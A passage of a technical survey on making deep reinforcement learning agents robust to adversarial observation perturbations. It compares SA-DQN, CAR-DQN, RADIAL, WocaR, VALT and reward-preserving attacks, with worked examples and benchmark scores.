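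Under the assumption, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one, so clean performance and robustness do not conflict. This policy picks the same action for $\hat{s}$ as for $s$, so an attack does not lower its value. Any other policy under attack behaves like some ordinary policy, and no ordinary policy has a higher value than the best one.

In a later paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the same group (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the assumption into the adversary, which may show only observations in $B(s)$ that have the same best action as $s$. They call this the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP and argue that it hardly differs from the SA-MDP in complex tasks. The two can differ only within a distance $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie or where the best action jumps. They estimate that these states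 take up a share of about $\epsilon^d$ when there are $d$ inputs.

That estimate is far too small for many tasks. It is right if ties occur only at isolated points. But if the best action changes across a boundary, the affected states form a layer along the whole boundary, and their share of all states is proportional to $\epsilon$. Suppose a task has 17 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the best action changes where the first input crosses 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, 10% of all states lie in that layer, while $0.05^{17}$ is about $10^{-22}$.

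A better defence of the assumption is that mistakes near such a boundary often lose little reward. If the action values change smoothly, two actions that tie on the boundary are almost equally good just beside it. The assumption is also plausible in Atari because changing each pixel by one level rarely turns a frame into a different game situation. It is much less plausible for a radius as large as Reacher's. The theory also assumes a finite list of actions. With continuous motor commands, the best command usually changes a little with every change of state, so the first assumption would fail almost everywhere.

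### Training on the largest error

If the best ordinary policy is robust, we still have to explain why ordinary DQN agents are so fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this fragility to how DQN measures its errors. DQN minimises the average difference between its Q-values and their targets, and that average can be small even when a few of the differences are large.

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the network is badly wrong in ten narrow intervals, each 0.0001 wide and centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The policy then makes mistakes in only 0.1% of states. But every state is within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can shift the observation by up to 0.05 can cause a mistake in any state. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average error is. In their example, keeping the largest error small prevents it, except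 near the point where the best action changes.

Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore searches for the largest error instead of the largest change in action. For a recorded step with state $s_i$, action $a_i$, reward $r_i$ and next state $s'_i$, the error is:

$$e_i = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i, a') - Q(\hat{s}, a_i) \Big|$$

The target uses the true next state, since that is the state the environment moves to. CAR-DQN then weights each step in the batch in proportion to $e^{e_i/\lambda}$, so larger errors count for more. A very small $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the largest error in the batch, while a very large one weights all errors almost equally.

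Unlike SA-DQN's penalty, CAR-DQN's loss uses the reward in the target at every perturbed observation, so it does more than preserve the action the network already ranks highest. When both methods used gradient search during training, CAR-DQN scored 43,286 in RoadRunner under a ten-step PGD attack, and SA-DQN scored 20,482.

The experiments support the search inside the ball more strongly than the focus on the largest error. Under PGD, a DQN trained on the ordinary average error scored 0 in RoadRunner. Adding the search but weighting all steps equally raised the score to 36,760, and a moderate weighting with $\lambda = 1$ raised it to 48,230. Counting only the largest error in each batch gave a score of 24,540, although that version is closest to the theory. It also wastes most of the data, because the other steps in the batch do not affect the weights.

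### Smoother policies and worst-case values

Several other groups have developed alternatives to the 2020 penalties. Shen and colleagues published a smoothness penalty the same year in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Policy*. Zhang and colleagues describe it as similar to their own but aimed at generalisation. According to Li and colleagues, it improved clean performance and robustness for TRPO and DDPG.

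RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) uses interval bounds to calculate how far each Q-value can move when the observation varies within the ball. Its loss penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the ranges of the other actions. WocaR (Liang et al., 2022) trains an additional critic to estimate the reward under a worst-case attack and combines it with the ordinary critic. WocaR estimates the effect of an attack using relaxation and gradient steps, so it needs no episodes run under attack.

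Li and colleagues trained these methods on the same hardware, starting from the same ordinary DQN. The table gives their average scores in BankHeist at a radius of 1/255.

| Method | Inner maximisation | Clean | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 1,317 | 22 |
| SA-DQN | gradient search | 1,249 | 966 |
| CAR-DQN | gradient search | 1,307 | 1,243 |
| SA-DQN | relaxation | 1,236 | 1,232 |
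| RADIAL-DQN | relaxation | 1,342 | 1,342 |
| WocaR-DQN | relaxation | 1,315 | 1,312 |
| CAR-DQN | relaxation | 1,350 | 1,348 |

RADIAL and CAR-DQN are practically tied here, and in Pong every robust method kept all 21 points. Training times differed more, with 4.5 million frames taking about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 20 for WocaR, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL. CAR-DQN's relaxation also uses plain interval bounds, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided because others had found training with them unstable.

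CAR-DQN's developers ran the comparison and had to reimplement WocaR for it. The attacks in the comparison all search one step at a time, so the scores may overstate how much reward these policies would keep against an adversary that plans ahead.

### Off-policy training against an adversary

A penalty on the change in action can make an agent's steps steadier, but it doesn't teach the agent to choose a safer route. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, use the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow and the other long and wide. An agent with clear vision should take the short bridge, but in fog the long one may be better. To learn this, the agent has to estimate its future reward under continued attack.

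ATLA can teach this, but its alternating training roughly doubles the experience required. The adversary's episodes also become outdated once the agent changes, so ATLA is hard to combine with off-policy algorithms, which need less experience because they reuse old records.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training the adversary separately. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so one critic can serve both. If $Q(s,a)$ estimates the agent's reward under continued attack, the value to the adversary of showing $\hat{s}$ is the average of $-Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy takes at $\hat{s}$. The adversary can learn this value without acting in the environment.

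Their method, VALT, also replaces the single worst observation with a distribution that favours harmful ones. In a simple version, the adversary shows $\hat{s}$ with a probability proportional to:

$$p(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}[Q(s,a)]}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $p$ is a uniform distribution over the ball, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the adversary prefers harmful observations. Suppose the ball contains only two observations, with average action values of 10 and 4. With $\alpha = 2$, the adversary shows the more harmful one, with value 4, 95% of the time. This share approaches 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero and 50% as $\alpha$ becomes very large.

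Nakanishi and colleagues built two versions of VALT on soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and report that both are robust and need less experience. The approach depends heavily on the critic because there is no separately trained adversary to expose its mistakes, so the agent will take the narrow bridge in fog if the critic overestimates the reward there.

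### Attacks that leave the task learnable

All of these methods use the same maximum radius in every state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this often makes the attack too strong in some states and too weak in others. An agent in an open field can recover from a completely wrong observation, but the same error on a narrow bridge may be fatal. If the agent has to cross the bridge to reach its goal, a strong attack there removes the only reward it could learn from.

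Their solution limits the attack by the reward it leaves within reach. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best achievable value without an attack, and let $Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable value under the strongest attack. An attack $\xi$ preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if:

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

$Q^{\xi}$ is the best value an agent can achieve once it has adapted to $\xi$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in VALT. If the best value is 100 without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack, $\alpha = 0.3$ allows only attacks under which an adapted agent can still achieve at least 30.

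The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which route the agent learns. Suppose a short route is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, while a long route is worth 90 and 50. If the attack reduces each route to its lower value, then with $\alpha = 0.3$ the short route is worth 44 and the long one 62, so the agent learns to take the long route. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the values are 92 and 86, and it learns to take the short one. The preference changes at $\alpha = 0.75$.

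For neural network policies, the method splits the attack into a direction and a magnitude. A critic learns the expected reward at each magnitude, and the program uses this estimate to choose a magnitude for each state, whereas a radius schedule strengthens the attack over time but uses the same radius in every state.

In a small grid world with attacks on the agent's movements, an agent trained against the worst case avoided the path to the goal, but one trained with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached it. Schott and colleagues also report that neural network policies trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wider range of attack strengths than those trained with a fixed or random radius, without losing clean performance.

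An attacker has no reason to weaken its attacks on the bridge once the policy is finished. If the only route crosses the bridge, a policy trained with weaker attacks there may still fall under a full-strength one. A tester should therefore use the full radius in every state, regardless of the limits used in training.
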